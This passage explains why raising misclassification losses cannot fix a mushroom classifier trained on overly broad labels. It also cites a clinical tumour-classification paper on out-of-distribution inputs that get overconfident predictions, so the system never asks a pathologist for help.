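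Changing the losses can't give the app that ability. If the loss from poison were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the app would ask about all 10,000 mushrooms, because it still couldn't tell which ones were dangerous. A network trained on one broad label may have lost the information that distinguishes the kinds of mushroom under that label, so the designer may need to train it on finer labels even if the user only wants to know whether a mushroom is safe.

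*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a paper on classifying tumours from their DNA, warns that a type of tumour missing from the training data may still get a high-confidence prediction. If the system trusts that confidence, it will calculate a small expected loss from acting and won't ask a pathologist for help.
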